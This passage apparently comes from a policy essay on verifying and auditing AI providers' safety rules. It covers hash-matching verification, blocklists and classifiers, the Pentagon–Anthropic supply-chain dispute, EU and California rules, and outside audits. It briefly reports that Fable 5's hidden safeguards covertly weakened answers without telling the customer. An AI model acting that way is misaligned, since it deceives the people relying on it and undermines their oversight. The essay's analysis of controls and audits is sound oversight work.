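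This would have made it difficult for one government to add images secretly, or for Apple to give one person a special list. It would not have shown that every image was abusive, and two organizations could still have made the same mistake or agreed to cheat. It also could not have prevented Apple from changing the whole design later. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after strong criticism and abandoned it in December 2022.

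Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) developed the idea further in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. Their methods let outside groups certify that they approve a secret list. The list's owner can also prove that a particular lawful image is not on it, and users eventually learn if the system wrongly flagged them. The researchers don't claim that cryptography can resolve every objection to this kind of scanning.

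The invented service could copy parts of this for its blocklist. It could prove to a newspaper that a politician's name is not on the list while keeping the entries secret. Requiring two outside organizations to submit each entry would be too slow, since the service's own analysts write most rules in response to new attacks. Instead, an outside reviewer could read the secret entries once a month and sign the list's hash.

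None of this works well for a classifier, because a classifier has no list of forbidden subjects to inspect. A proof that the log includes the classifier's weights doesn't show whether the classifier blocks articles about a politician. The reviewer would have to test it with prompts, and might still miss a forbidden subject.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, one of Anthropic's largest potential customers, made the company's power over its model a legal issue. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

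The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might interfere with software the military depended on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes one of them, Eric Hamilton, as saying the company might object to a military operation and "manipulate the software". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the government feared that the model could contain restrictions the government "isn't aware of". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government also worried Anthropic could withdraw its service at any time.

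Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter the military's tools without permission and did not want to second-guess its operations. If the model was unsuitable, the military could decline to buy it. Axios noted that the administration was looking for a way to use Anthropic's Mythos model while defending the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage.

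The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon made two designations under different laws. A federal court in California temporarily blocked one on March 26, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to pause the other, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

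In August, the California court ruled that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 3, a Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

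Technical controls could settle some of this. If the military ran a pinned copy of the model on its own servers, and those servers accepted only updates signed with both Anthropic's key and the military's, Anthropic could not change the model alone. It also could not switch off that copy remotely, unless the software needed a license from Anthropic to keep running. An independent engineer could check who controlled the servers and keys, which determines whether Anthropic lacked the power to alter the military's tools.

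Signatures would not reveal a restriction that was already in the model on delivery. Fable 5's hidden safeguards show that a supplier can weaken answers without telling the customer, though they came three months after the designation and so can't have caused it. The military would have to test for such restrictions itself, and its tests could miss one that applied only to rare requests. No technical control would resolve the original disagreement over what the military may do with Claude.

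### What laws and commitments require

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and treats input and output filters as possible safety measures. Signatories describe their measures in a report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

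A company that removed its weapons classifier would almost certainly have to update its report. One that added "kill" to a blocklist probably would not, even if this blocked 100,000 requests a day, because the safety chapter covers severe risks, not excessive blocking. The full report goes to the AI Office. Customers get other technical documentation, but the code doesn't require a company to tell them about each filter change.

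California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to publish any material change to it within 30 days, with reasons. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer could change thousands of safety rules without changing its framework or its model.

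Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But the law's definition covers tampering only if it involves a frontier model's weights and leads to death or injury. An intruder who switched off a safety classifier for two hours would not trigger that part of the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

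Outside audits have since returned as a voluntary commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will cover changes to safety rules. The companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

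An audit of safety updates need not be expensive. At the invented service, an auditor could pick 60 of the year's 21,900 changes at random from the public log and ask for the reason, approvals and test results behind each one. If 5% of all changes had skipped a step, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should also choose some servers without warning, hash the rules in those servers' memory and look for the hashes in the log, because a sample drawn from the log can't include a rule that someone installed without logging it.
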